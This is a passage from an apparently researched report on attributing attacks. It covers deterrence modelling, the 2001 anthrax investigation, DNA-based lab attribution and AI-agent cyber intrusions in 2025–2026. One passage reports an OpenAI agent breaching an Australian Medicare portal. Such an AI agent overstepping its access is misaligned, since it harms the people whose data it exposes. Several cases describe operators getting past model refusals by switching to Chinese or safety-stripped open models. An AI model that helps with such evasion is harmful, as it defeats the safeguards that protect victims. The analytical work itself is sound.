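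Iran then learns to detect every Israeli attack, but the newly detected attacks appear to come from Saudi Arabia. If both countries kept attacking at their old rates, evidence pointing to Saudi Arabia would be right only 38% of the time, so Iran stops acting on it. Saudi Arabia therefore attacks at every opportunity. This lowers the reliability of evidence pointing to Israel to 62%, and Iran stops acting on that too. Iran's improved detection has thus led both countries to attack whenever they can.

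The second change that can backfire is looking for conclusive evidence. Suppose the United States will often retaliate against North Korea when an attack comes from North Korean servers. It then discovers a snippet of code that only North Koreans use, which it can find in a quarter of their attacks. An attack without the snippet now looks slightly less likely to be North Korean. In the paper's example, the probability of retaliation without the snippet falls from two-thirds to one-third, and North Korea attacks in 33% of cases instead of 25%. Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* (2018) reports Baliga's explanation that weak evidence looks weaker once the defender expects to find something better.

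The result depends on the attackers knowing how good the defender's methods are. An improvement they never hear of can only help the defender. More information also makes retaliation more accurate, which may be worth some loss of deterrence. The examples show that harm is possible, but not how often it happens.

### Why commit in advance, and to what

A defender that waits until after an attack to decide whether to retaliate weighs the benefit of hitting the guilty party against the risk of hitting someone innocent. It leaves out the attacks that a firm policy would have discouraged, because retaliation can no longer prevent them. Baliga and colleagues find that a defender who can commit to a policy beforehand should retaliate more often after at least some signals, and that every attacker then attacks less, or at least no more.

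A defender that commits in advance to a retaliation policy should not retaliate after every signal. In one example, a defender that has made no commitment retaliates half the time after both moderate and strong evidence. The best commitment is to retaliate three-quarters of the time after strong evidence and never after moderate evidence. Because this commitment deters some attacks, a larger share of the moderate signals are false alarms, and retaliating after them does more harm.

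This counts against a proposal by the security writers Richard Clarke and Robert Knake to hold governments responsible for any cyberattack launched from their territory. Such a rule could have led the United States to punish the Emirates in 1998. *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence*, a shorter essay for policymakers by Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, recommends strong retaliation when the origin is clear and restraint when it is not. It also recommends aiming threats at the adversaries who are easiest to deter, either because their attacks are easy to trace or because they have much to lose. The most aggressive adversaries may fit neither description.

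In the model, giving the defender a harsher weapon never weakens deterrence, but giving it a milder one can. A defender unsure who attacked may choose the milder response where it would otherwise have used the severe one, and attackers expect this.

Criminal law works much like the recommended commitment. A legislature sets the penalties before anyone offends, and courts refuse to convict on weak evidence, even when the public is angry. The same essay's warning about retaliating on a guess applies more to armed forces and intelligence agencies, which can act on much weaker evidence.

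### Five suspects and ten thousand

The model's examples involve a handful of states. With small AI developers, there might be thousands of suspects, which changes what the same evidence can prove.

Suppose an attack has certainly happened, exactly one of n suspects is guilty, and all were equally likely at the start. Investigators then find evidence that is L times likelier if one particular suspect did it than if any other did. The formula for βᵢ(s) reduces to

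probability of guilt = L / (L + n − 1)

Suppose the evidence makes one suspect 100 times likelier to be responsible than each of the others (L = 100). With five suspects, the probability that this suspect is responsible is 100/104, or about 96%, which would satisfy a court that required 95%. With 10,000 suspects, it is 100/10,099, or about 1%. To reach 95% with n suspects, L must be 19 × (n − 1).

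| Equally likely suspects | Probability of guilt when L = 100 | L needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 96% | 76 |
| 100 | 50% | 1,881 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 189,981 |

Investigators can reach an L of 190,000 by combining independent pieces of evidence, because their L values multiply. With 10,000 suspects, two pieces with an L of 100 each raise the probability that a particular suspect is responsible to 50%, and a third such piece raises it to 99%. Investigators need evidence that rules out nearly everybody at once. In Solar Sunrise, almost anyone with a modem could have been the intruder, but one provider's records cut the list to two customers.

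The pieces of evidence must be independent, though, and a false flag can make them all point to the wrong person at once. Suppose 5% of attackers plant evidence against someone else. If they choose their victims at random among the 10,000 suspects, any one suspect is very unlikely to have been framed, so otherwise perfect evidence against him still makes him about 95% likely to be guilty. But if they all frame the same well-known developer, who is no more likely than anyone else to attack, the likelihood ratio L for the evidence against him is only 20, and he is only about 0.2% likely to be guilty. Investigators therefore have reason to be more wary of evidence that points to a well-known suspect.

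A large crowd also changes the model's main result. Among 10,000 suspects, one who doubles his attacks barely affects the suspicion on each of the others, but the size of the crowd already gives them enough cover. If the evidence never makes anyone likely enough to be guilty, the defender never retaliates, every cutoff falls to zero, and anyone who expects the slightest gain will attack.

Punishing every developer would not solve this. In the model, only one attacker at a time has an opportunity, so a suspect who passes up his chance knows that nobody else is attacking at that moment. With thousands of developers, someone else might attack soon anyway and get him punished, so holding back would hardly lower his risk. The state would also have punished thousands of innocent people.

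### Attackers who are unknown or unafraid

The defender in the model knows who all the possible attackers are and roughly how much each would gain. A real defender would probably not have even a list of 10,000 possible attackers. In 1998, Iraq was an obvious suspect, but nobody had considered the teenagers.

An incomplete list makes the known suspects look guiltier than they are. In the earlier case of five known suspects, suppose there is a 50% chance that the attacker is a stranger, and that the evidence, perhaps a connection through a particular country, fits a stranger just as well as it fits the main suspect. The probability that the main suspect is guilty is then about 17%, but a defender who forgot about strangers would put it at 96%. The Emirnet connection was evidence of this sort, because Iraqi traffic would be expected to pass through that provider, but anyone else's could have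 too.

The defender cannot retaliate against an attacker it has never heard of, whatever the signal, so his cutoff is zero until an investigation turns up his name. The advice to concentrate on the people who are easiest to deter does not help either, because nobody knows what he fears losing or how traceable he is. He may not know how traceable he is himself. If small developers overestimate the state's ability to find them, some will be deterred by a risk that is smaller than they think. The Solar Sunrise teenagers seem to have underestimated it, though a lawyer for one of them said afterwards that they had been thoroughly frightened.

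An attacker who values the attack above any possible penalty has an xᵢ above 1, and even certain retaliation does not deter him. He also weakens the deterrence of other people. Suppose a thief and a fanatic could both have carried out an attack, and investigators cannot tell their work apart. The more often the fanatic attacks, the more reasonable it is to suspect him, and the less the thief has to fear. This follows from Baliga and colleagues' main result and requires only a small group of suspects. Stopping the fanatic by other means, such as denying him the tools, would therefore also help deter the thief.

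## The 2001 anthrax letters: tracing one anonymous expert

The FBI found the Solar Sunrise teenagers in about three weeks. In the autumn of 2001, someone posted anthrax spores to two American senators and several news organisations, and the Justice Department did not close that case until February 2010. If the department is right that the attacker was one anonymous person with technical skill, the case is a useful precedent for a lone AI developer. But the anthrax investigators had advantages that investigators looking for such a developer could not count on.

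### A thousand suspects

According to the US Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010), the attacker sent at least five envelopes in two mailings, postmarked 18 September and 9 October. At least 22 people caught anthrax and five died, including two postal workers. About 10,000 others took antibiotics as a precaution, and a sorting centre in Washington stayed closed for more than two years. The letters carried the date of the 11 September attacks and slogans such as "Death to America", as though an Islamist group had written them.

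Nobody noticed the attack for more than two weeks. Doctors mistook the first skin infections for spider bites and other minor complaints. Investigators had reason to suspect terrorism only after two employees of the same publishing company happened to go to the same Florida hospital, where doctors diagnosed inhaled anthrax. Even then, investigators could not tell whether a government, a terrorist organisation or one person was responsible.

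A task force of 25 to 30 full-time investigators spent more than 600,000 hours on the case. They conducted over 10,000 interviews on six continents, carried out 80 searches and looked into 1,040 people, more than 400 of them in depth.

Most of the usual clues did not help identify the attacker. Investigators took almost a year, and swabbed 621 mailboxes, to find the one in Princeton, New Jersey, where the attacker had posted the letters. The only human DNA on the envelopes came from an FBI technician. Investigators compared marks on the letters with copies from more than a thousand photocopier tests and found no match. They also collected 10.4 million records of visits to the victims' websites, in case the attacker had looked up the addresses online. Two internet addresses had visited all the relevant pages before the mailings, but both belonged to automated programs that index the web.

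### The wrong scientist

With so little physical evidence, the task force ranked people by their access to anthrax, their skills, their possible motives and what others alleged about them. Hundreds of people met at least one of these criteria. The department describes 18 of them, including a postal worker who had resigned shortly before the mailings, a scientist who had travelled to New Jersey at about the time of the mailings, and a microbiologist who killed himself after the attacks. Investigators eventually ruled out all 18.

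Steven Hatfill was the best-known suspect of those years. He had worked at USAMRIID, the US Army's infectious disease laboratory in Maryland, from 1997 to 1999. Eight people gave his name to the FBI in the first four months. He had boasted to colleagues that he knew how to turn anthrax into a weapon, and had commissioned a study of an attack by letter. He had refilled a prescription for an anthrax antibiotic two days before each mailing. In August 2002 the public learned that the FBI was interested in him.

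All of this had an innocent explanation. Hatfill had a persistent sinus and bronchial infection, and people who work in biodefence often write such scenarios for training. Investigators finally excluded him when laboratory evidence pointed to a batch of anthrax he had never had access to. He had sued the government over leaks to the press, and in June 2008 it agreed to a settlement worth about $5.8 million.

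With more than a thousand people under scrutiny, a few innocent ones were likely to look this suspicious by coincidence.

### One flask in Maryland

All the victims who died were infected with the Ames strain of anthrax. Scientists have found this strain in nature only once, in a dead cow in Texas in 1981, so the attacker had almost certainly obtained it from a laboratory. But according to a later scientific review published by the National Academies Press, the federal government had not systematically tracked which laboratories held it. The FBI built its own list from shipping records, the inventories of more than 100 high-security laboratories, interviews and scientific publications. It identified 15 laboratories in the United States and three abroad that held the strain, and obtained a sample of every Ames culture they reported.

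When technicians grew spores from the letters, a small percentage of the colonies looked different from the rest. Geneticists traced these differences to mutations and chose four as markers. Nobody had done this with anthrax before, so outside laboratories had to develop and validate a test for each marker, which took years. Of the 1,070 samples in the collection, eight had all four mutations. Laboratory records linked all eight to a single flask at USAMRIID, labelled RMR-1029 and kept by Bruce Ivins, an anthrax vaccine researcher.

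By 2007 the task force could therefore focus on people who had been able to reach that flask. In the weeks around the mailings, fourteen people had access to the rooms where Ivins kept it. According to door records, he spent less than nine hours there on evenings and weekends between January and July 2001, but more than 31 in September alone. He was there alone on the nights before each mailing period, and said he had gone to escape a difficult home life. Investigators also checked several hundred people who might have had access since 1997, including staff at two outside institutions that had received samples.

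Other evidence was circumstantial. The envelopes came from a batch that post offices in Maryland and Virginia had sold. Ivins's vaccine programme was in trouble before the attacks and revived after them, and the department considers this his motive. He had also helped the FBI interpret the powder early in the investigation, because few people in the country knew as much about anthrax. The experts the police need most may also be suspects, and this could happen again with any rare skill.

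Ivins died of an overdose on 29 July 2008, while prosecutors were preparing to seek an indictment, so no court ever tested the evidence against him. In a June 2007 email that PBS published, he had written that anyone indicted over the letters, even for a minor part, faced the death penalty.

If the Justice Department is right that Ivins sent the letters, the threat of execution failed to deter a man with a career and a family to lose. Saving his vaccine programme would have been worth little to him in prison, so he presumably expected to stay anonymous. In Becker's terms, the punishment (F) was very large, but the probability of conviction (p) was too low to deter him. However, the department also describes severe mental illness, so Ivins may not have weighed the risk in this way at all.

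### What the science could not settle

In 2008, the FBI asked for an independent review of its laboratory work. The National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) concluded that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. The genetic results were consistent with an origin in Ivins's flask but did not prove it, and the Justice Department had overstated the link.

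One reason was that the same mutations might have arisen independently in another culture, a possibility that the FBI had not rigorously explored. The committee also could not confirm that the collection of samples covered every laboratory with the strain. Laboratories had exchanged and mixed their stocks, and the FBI's instructions for taking samples were too loose to ensure that everyone followed the same procedure.

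The FBI also relied on its suspects to supply samples. The department believed that Ivins had submitted a misleading one in 2002, but the committee found the genetic evidence for this weaker than the department had stated. The department had also inferred that the attacker had considerable skill, and it ruled out other people with access to the flask partly because it judged that they lacked the ability. The committee saw no scientific basis for judging how skilled the attacker was.

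The committee did not review the police evidence and took no position on anyone's guilt. Given its findings, the flask is a good lead, and the case against Ivins is plausible but rests heavily on his behaviour. That may be enough to persuade a historian, but it would have been hard to justify a military strike on that basis.

### If the weapon were software

Investigators could narrow the list of suspects because the attacker had used a rare strain. Only 18 known laboratories had it, and they kept records of shipments, experiments and who had entered which room. The records had gaps, including 14 withdrawals missing from Ivins's log for the flask, but they dated from before the attacks, and the FBI used them years later to work out who could have sent the letters.

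Someone who trained an AI at home would leave few such records. A shop might have a record of selling him the graphics cards, but the sale would look like any other customer's. He would have no electronic door log at home and no colleagues there to notice that he was working late.

Bacteria also accumulate mutations as they multiply, so a batch can carry traces of its history, whereas copies of a computer file are identical however many people have passed them on. A model trained from scratch would be distinctive, because training normally begins from random numbers. If police recovered a copy from an attack and found the same model on a suspect's computer, that would be much stronger evidence than a match on four mutations. But they would first need a suspect to search, and an attack over the internet might not leave them a copy of the model.

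Investigators would still have payments, internet traffic, electricity bills and anything the developer had told other people. They could also look for people with the right expertise and a motive. The anthrax task force spent its first years on that last approach, which produced a thousand suspects and led it to wrongly suspect Hatfill.

This kind of investigation would also be slow with more suspects. The task force spent 600,000 hours and looked into 1,040 people, or roughly 580 hours per person. This is a crude figure, since much of the time went on the letters and the laboratory work, but at the same rate 10,000 suspects would take about 2,900 person-years. A government could commit that much labor after a terrible attack, but probably not after every serious one.

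### How often investigators identify terrorists

Most terrorist attacks are easier to attribute than the anthrax letters were. In *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, Lieber and Press (2013) examined whether a government could pass a nuclear weapon to a terrorist group and remain anonymous. They used the Global Terrorism Database, an academic catalogue of incidents, to calculate the share of attacks with an identified perpetrator among more than 18,000 attacks between 1998 and 2008. They then compared that share across death tolls and locations.

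The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New Study Downplays Threat of “Nuclear Handoff,” But Nuclear Terrorism Threat Remains* (2013) reports that the attribution rate was 40% for attacks that killed at most four people and 73% for those that killed more than 100. For attacks that killed ten or more in the United States or the territory of a major ally, it was 97%. Lieber and Press concluded that a state could not expect a nuclear attack by proxy to stay anonymous, and so would fear retaliation.

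Leah (2013), in *Article Review 25*, reports that the overall rate stays between 40% and 45% under different rules for classifying doubtful cases. She found the argument persuasive but noted that it assumes the nuclear material would come from a state. It might come from an individual, such as the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan, who sold nuclear technology. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation made a similar point about theft, which it considers a more likely route to a terrorist bomb than a deliberate gift.

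A bigger problem with applying these figures to anonymous developers is that they do not separate attackers who hid from those who did not. Many terrorists want publicity and claim responsibility, while others die at the scene and leave a body to identify. Suppose 80% of the attackers behind those deadly Western attacks did one or the other. Investigators must then have identified 85% of the rest for the total to reach 97%. But if 95% did, investigators identified only 40% of those who tried to stay hidden. The 97% also rests on far fewer cases than the full 18,000, because such deadly attacks are rare in these countries.

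Identifying a group is also easier than identifying a person. Knowing the group may be enough to retaliate against a sponsor or an armed organisation, but a criminal court has to know which individual to convict.

The database can include only attacks that somebody recognised as attacks. *The biosecurity benefits of genetic engineering attribution* (Lewis, Jordan and colleagues, 2020) mentions the Rajneeshees, a religious group in Oregon that gave 751 people food poisoning in 1984. Health officials first blamed careless food handling. About a year later, they learned that the poisoning was deliberate, after the group's leader accused some of his own followers. An attack by AI could also pass for an accident, for instance if it looked like an ordinary equipment failure.

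Deadlier attacks probably have higher attribution rates, for reasons only some of which would apply to an attack from a distance. Governments investigate mass murder harder than a small bombing, and would do so if the weapon were an AI. But a large conventional attack also tends to involve several people, who may talk, and explosives or vehicles, which someone had to buy and bring to the target. A capable AI might let one person cause as much harm without accomplices and without going near the victims. The anthrax attacker stayed away from the victims by using the post, and investigators took about six years to settle on a suspect despite enormous effort.

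### Recognising a designer from the DNA

Alley, Turpin and colleagues (2020) report in *A machine learning toolkit for genetic engineering attribution to facilitate biosecurity* that the anthrax investigation took nearly a decade and cost about $100 million. They are among several groups that have tried to make such investigations faster and more precise. Their approach, genetic engineering attribution, uses an organism's DNA to predict which laboratory designed it.

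Biologists who modify an organism can usually reach the same result in many ways, and their choices depend on their training, habits and available materials. Nielsen and Voigt (2018), in *Deep learning to predict the lab-of-origin of engineered DNA*, showed that a neural network could learn these preferences. They trained it on 42,364 plasmids from Addgene, a repository that records who deposited each one. Plasmids are small DNA molecules that laboratories use as everyday tools. The network usually relied on a combination of choices that were each quite common, since a plasmid rarely had a single feature that identified its designer.

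Alley and colleagues used a larger set of almost 82,000 plasmids. An algorithm picked out 1,000 recurring stretches of DNA. A neural network then took each plasmid's sequence of these stretches, and six simple traits such as its resistance to antibiotics, and estimated the probability that it came from each laboratory. The researchers never put plasmids from the same family in both the training and test sets, so the network could not succeed by recognising a near copy.

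Other researchers used different methods. *PlasmidHawk improves lab of origin prediction of engineered plasmids using sequence alignment* (Wang, Kille and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that matches fragments directly, so it can show an investigator exactly which pieces of DNA support the answer. *Deep metric learning improves lab of origin prediction of genetically engineered plasmids* (Camargo, Soares and colleagues, 2021) describes a network trained to represent plasmids and laboratories in a common form and rank the most likely matches. In a public competition in 2020, 299 teams tried to beat the existing methods on Alley's data. *Analysis of the first genetic engineering attribution challenge* (Crook, Warmbrod and colleagues, 2022) reports the results.

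| Source | First guess correct | Correct answer among the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Nielsen and Voigt | 48% | 70% |
| Alley and colleagues | 70% | 85% |
| Wang and colleagues | 76% | 85% |
| Camargo and colleagues | not given | 90% |
| Best competition entry, in Crook and colleagues | 82% | 95% |

The data sets differ somewhat, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Still, a random guess among the competition's 1,314 categories would be right less than once in a thousand tries.

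Ruling laboratories out may matter more to an investigator. The winning competition entry needed a list of only 11 laboratories to include the right one 95% of the time. To reach 99%, even a combination of the four winning entries needed a list of 177. That is far fewer than 1,314, but each of the 177 might employ dozens of people.

Most of the winners also gave probabilities that did not match how often they were right. After Alley and colleagues adjusted their model to correct this problem, its probabilities were off by an average of 1.6 percentage points. The average error for three of the four competition winners was 23.5 points. A defender who will act only above 75% certainty cannot safely rely on a probability that may be that far off.

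### Designers who have never published

These accuracy figures come from tests on work that scientists had put their names to. Lewis and colleagues point out that nobody had tested the methods on people trying to conceal authorship, who might imitate another laboratory. They argue that attribution could still discourage such people, because disguise takes extra work and leaves some risk of discovery. Attribution would do little to deter someone who intends to claim responsibility.

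This kind of method also cannot identify a laboratory that is missing from its training data. If there is a one-in-ten chance that the culprit's laboratory is included, a method that is right 82% of the time for known laboratories would identify the culprit's laboratory in only about 8% of cases. A laboratory that has published only a little work may also be impossible to identify. Of the 3,751 laboratories in the competition data, 2,438 (nearly two-thirds) had deposited fewer than ten plasmids each, and the organisers put them all into a single category called "Unknown Engineered".

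Training data are scarcest for the most dangerous pathogens, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Tracing engineered biothreats with AI forensics* (2025). Laboratories that handle these pathogens seldom contribute to public repositories, and secret laboratories never would. Too few genomes of engineered pathogens have been published to train a reliable model, and a model trained mainly on plasmids would have limited accuracy on such genomes. If the laboratory is unknown, the article suggests predicting its country or region, because neighbouring laboratories may share methods. Alley and colleagues had identified the correct country out of 33 in 76% of cases, excluding the United States, which accounted for more than half of the plasmids.

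None of this would have helped in 2001, because nobody had engineered the anthrax in the letters. The method relies on analyzing a designer's choices, so it doesn't work when an attacker uses a natural strain.

Research has since turned to more realistic tests. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran a competition between March and July 2026 with $180,000 in prizes. Teams had to find and characterise pathogens in complex environmental samples in the first round, and determine where engineered pathogens had come from in the second. DARPA announced the final winners in *Bio-Attribution Challenge yields tools to define biothreat origins at speed, scale* (2026).

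AI may weaken the signature that a scientist's habits leave in the DNA he designs, because AI models can now write DNA sequences and make the choices for him. *Tracing model-generated DNA with position-independent watermarking* (2026) proposes that models add a hidden mark to the DNA they write, which otherwise carries no record of its origin. The mark could lead investigators to a company's model and perhaps, through the company's customer records, to a user. Someone who had secretly trained his own model would have no reason to add the mark and would have no customer records.

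## AI-run computer intrusions in 2025 and 2026: what investigators could trace

In 2025, attackers began to leave whole stages of computer intrusions to AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out a long task and chooses each step itself. As far as anyone knows, none of these attackers had trained a powerful model. But some ran downloaded models on their own machines, where no AI company could monitor the activity. These attackers are the closest existing parallel to an anonymous developer with their own AI.

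### From technical traces to a judgement

Investigators of an intrusion start with technical details and try to identify who was responsible. *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (2015), by the security scholars Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan, treats attribution as a matter of degree and divides the work into three levels.

At the tactical level, analysts examine how the intruders got in, including the code they used, the addresses they connected from and the hours they worked. At the operational level, analysts combine these traces into an account of the whole operation, including how much preparation it needed, what the intruders took and whether their methods match those of any known group. At the strategic level, they ask who would have wanted the intrusion and why. They check each level against the others. If the code looks like a spy agency's but the intruders took only credit card numbers, part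 of the analysis is wrong. Finally, someone has to state a conclusion and how confident they are in it.

American intelligence agencies grade their confidence as high, moderate or low. High confidence means that a judgement rests on good information from several sources, and moderate confidence means that the information is credible but not well corroborated. The grades describe the evidence and are not probabilities, so a defender who will retaliate only when 75% sure can't treat "high" as meeting that threshold. Security companies use the same words without a common standard. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* mentions a Chinese-speaking operator called knaithe or KnYuan, and the research group Unit 42 reported moderate confidence in that case. An alias and a language are useful to an intelligence analyst, but police have to identify the person before they can make an arrest.

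*Dark models*, an opinion article (Lee, 2026), describes an attack on Taiwan's government in July 2026 in which up to eight AI agents spent four days mapping 21 government systems. They took over at least 85 accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records. Dream, the Israeli security company that described the attack, found that each request on its own looked like part of an ordinary security scan. The attack differed from a scan in what the same account did next on other systems, according to TechRadar's *World first autonomous end to end AI attack against Taiwan*.

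That established how the attack worked, but the tool did not identify the operator, who had assembled it from two open-source frameworks that anyone can download. His notes were in simplified Chinese, the script of mainland China, and his targets were the kind that Beijing's intelligence services would choose, so Dream inferred that he used mainland Chinese. Taiwan's digital ministry said only that the hackers were overseas, according to Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* (2026).

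Notes written in simplified Chinese would be of little use to a prosecutor, because more than a billion people read the script and an attacker could plant such notes to incriminate a more likely suspect. They might still persuade a government to complain to Beijing.

### Counting the attacks that somebody noticed

In November 2026, *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using* (Miessler, 2026) announced a public record of cyberattacks in which the attackers used AI or credibly may have. By 17 November the record, *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), listed 289 reported attacks: 5 from 2023, 27 from 2024, 80 from 2025 and 177 from 2026. In most cases AI only assisted a person, for example by faking a voice on the telephone. But the number in which AI did some of the attacking itself rose from none in 2024 to 13 in 2025 and 79 in 2026.

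The evidence for AI's involvement is uneven. Miessler's record lists 146 of the cases as confirmed, 110 as strong and 33 as suspected. Only 57 were reported by two or more independent publishers, so for most of these attacks outsiders have to trust a single company or agency. The grades concern whether the attacker used AI, so a case can count as confirmed even when nobody has any idea who the attacker was.

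All of these counts cover only published reports, so they leave out attacks that nobody noticed, attacks that victims kept quiet about, and attacks in which nobody recognised the AI's part. Some of the growth since 2024 may come from security companies looking harder.

The missing cases matter because careful attackers are probably overrepresented among them. Suppose 200 of 1,000 attackers are careless and 800 are careful. Investigators notice 150 of the careless ones and trace 100, but notice only 50 of the careful ones and trace five. Someone who studied only the noticed attacks would conclude that investigators trace 53% of attackers (105 of 200), while an attacker's chance of being traced is about 10% (105 of 1,000).

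In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that their employer Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account from 0 to 100 based on the threat its user posed, how much the model could contribute and the possible damage. The share of accounts at medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second, though better detection may explain part of the increase.

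This sample has its own bias. The researchers included only the banned accounts with enough detail to analyse. It also leaves out everyone who escaped the company's notice or used another model. Because the researchers anonymised the data, it can't show how many of the people behind the 832 accounts were ever identified by police.

### What an AI company can see

A company that runs a model on its own computers can record what users ask it to do. If someone uses the model in an attack, the company can therefore see instructions that the victims cannot.

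In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal it labelled GTG-2002 had used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including health-care providers, emergency services and government bodies. He threatened to publish the data unless they paid, sometimes demanding more than $500,000. Anthropic could see that one operator was behind all the attacks, while each victim could see only its own network and ransom note.

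Anthropic's second large case, GTG-1002, came in November 2025. The attackers targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a few. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. According to Guru and colleagues, people chose the direction and controlled the final removal of data, while Claude explored the networks and selected the next steps. Anthropic attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group but published little of its evidence. Several security researchers criticized this at the time, and outsiders still can't check the attribution.

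Logs of this kind contain the attacker's instructions in his own words, when he gave them and the names of his targets, so they are unusually good evidence of intent. They are weaker evidence of identity, because they are tied to an account that may have been opened with false details. Anthropic closed the accounts in both cases and passed information to the authorities. Losing an account is a very small penalty, and mostly just denies the attacker the use of a model until he finds another.

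The logs also help only if the company reads them and reports what it finds. Lee argues that attacks with Chinese models are harder to trace because their developers do not report criminal use. In the July attack on Taiwan, Dream could not tell which model the agents ran on, so investigators would not have known which company to ask. The hacker knaithe chose the Chinese model DeepSeek after Western models refused to help with his attacks, according to OECD's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks*, an automatically generated summary. His autonomous attacks failed, and he succeeded only with conventional methods.

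*Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that one of OpenAI's own agents breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026. The government did not hear of the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

Rid and Buchanan's strategic level helps little with an intrusion like this one. Analysts who asked which government or gang wanted Australian health data would have been looking for a motive that no person had. Although OpenAI is a large company with a reputation and a legal department, the government still waited about three months. A hobbyist whose home-made agent had done the same thing might not notice, and would have good reason to say nothing if he did.

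### An operator who left his server open

In November 2026 the security company Acronis described an attacker who mostly did not rely on an AI company. According to Acronis' *BOSSAI*, a lone operator in Taiwan used 12 AI agents, which he called BOSSAI, against hundreds of organisations in 11 countries. The targets included banks, universities, military systems and emergency services.

He had first tried commercial models. They helped him build his infrastructure but refused to find or exploit weaknesses, and several asked him for proof that the work was legal. Chinese open-source models also refused and gave him long warnings about the law. He then switched to models that he could run himself, with their safety training removed. These followed his instructions but were much less competent. They reported flaws that did not exist and skipped a Honduran military base because they classed it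 as outside their task. The Hacker News' *Taiwan-Based Hacker Used BOSSAI AI Agents to Steal Taipei Emergency Dispatch Records* (2026) adds that the agents could not communicate with each other, so he had to paste one agent's output into another by hand. The agents collected data from, or gained access to, about ten organisations.

No provider had logs of these attacks, but the operator had kept his own. Acronis found his base of operations, a server that looked like a badly configured development machine. It held more than 90,000 files, including his command history, the stolen data and the agents' conversations. From these, Acronis concluded with high confidence that he was one person living in Hualien, a city on Taiwan's east coast.

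Taiwanese police found him through a different lead, a funeral operator surnamed Su whom they had arrested on 2 September. 詹 (2026), in *非法殯葬業者勾結駭客 AI入侵消防系統截聽救護通訊*, a report for Taiwan's public broadcaster, writes that Su had argued furiously with a bereaved family and that the officers who responded found drugs on him. Su had told families that the authorities had sent him to arrange the funeral, and the police wondered how he always learned of deaths so quickly.

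報新聞's *駭入消防救護系統、截聽派遣無線電搶喪葬生意 中壢警溯源再逮4人2人羈押* (2026) gives the police account of what followed. Investigators compared abnormal connections to the emergency services' systems with internet records and identified three men with technical backgrounds, who had allegedly been supplying Su with ambulance dispatch data since April. After a little more than two months, police arrested all three, along with a man who had sold Su a radio for listening to dispatchers. A court ordered two of the alleged hackers held in custody, and the third was released on bail of 137,000 Taiwan dollars.

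Acronis was highly confident that there was one operator, but the police arrested three people. Both may be right, since one man could have run the agents while the others had different jobs. Radar Digital's *Taiwan investigates ambulance data theft using AI* (2026) points out that the authorities have not shown that the three took part in every attack Acronis described, and that no court has convicted them. The location does match, because police searched homes in Hualien and two other places. The files showed in great detail how the operator worked, but Acronis could not work out what he wanted, beyond presumably money, and the explanation came from a customer.

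A second operator gave himself away in a similar way. VULONE's *China-Linked Hackers Targeted Governments Across Asia. We Hacked Their Infrastructure* describes 66 AI-driven operations against governments and companies that one person ran over 16 days from a single exposed server. He had reached 48 systems before his files leaked online.

### Few arrests, and those close to home

In October 2026, South Korea made its first arrests for large-scale hacking with AI. The Korea Times' *Cybercrime ring busted over AI-powered data theft targeting hospitals, businesses* (2026) reports that police caught seven people suspected of stealing 8.2 million personal records from more than 90 organisations and demanding a total of 360 million won. Police sent the alleged leader, who is 32, to prosecutors in custody. He had no formal training in computing but had once worked for a security company, carrying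 out mock attacks.

何 (2026), in *南韓首偵AI輔助駭客案 七人遭捕竊逾800萬筆個資*, adds that the hacker started using AI tools at the end of August and broke into 60 companies in the next 44 days. He had taken about a year to break into the other 30 or so, so his rate rose roughly sixteenfold, although experience may explain some of the increase. Only 15 organisations had reported any damage when police announced the arrests, which suggests that public records can miss many intrusions.

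Attackers also stole data on at least 68,000 people from at least seven South Korean financial institutions that autumn. By early October, the authorities had found 33 internet addresses, according to Smalley's *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (2026). The security company CrowdStrike found personal details that seemed to belong to the attacker and concluded that he might be a 26-year-old in the Chinese province of Guangdong, according to AsiaOne's *CrowdStrike says China-based suspect used AI tools in South Korean bank hacks* (2026). If CrowdStrike is right and the man is a Chinese citizen, he still has little to fear from a South Korean court, because Chinese law forbids extraditing citizens.

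In the largest theft of the period, hackers took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October 2026. The FBI blamed the North Korean group TraderTraitor, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). Binance investigated and found that the hackers had spent months preparing, which included holding sham job interviews and hijacking an AI tool. North Korean hackers had posed as recruiters before, so the method fits the FBI's conclusion. The security executive Ori Segal told The Jerusalem Post that the AI tool was Binance's own and that the other steps had needed no AI.

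| Case | What the attribution rests on | Suspect | Known consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-2002, 2025 | AI company's logs | One criminal, not publicly named | Accounts closed |
| GTG-1002, 2025 | AI company's logs | Chinese state-sponsored group | Accounts closed |
| Taiwan's government, 2026 | Operator's notes and choice of targets | User of mainland Chinese | None |
| BOSSAI, 2026 | Arrest of a customer, connection records, open server | Three men in Taiwan | Two in custody, one on bail |
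| Seoul extortion, 2026 | Police investigation | Seven people in South Korea | Alleged leader in custody |
| South Korean banks, 2026 | Personal details found by a security company | Perhaps a man in Guangdong | None |
| Binance, 2026 | FBI investigation | North Korean group | None |

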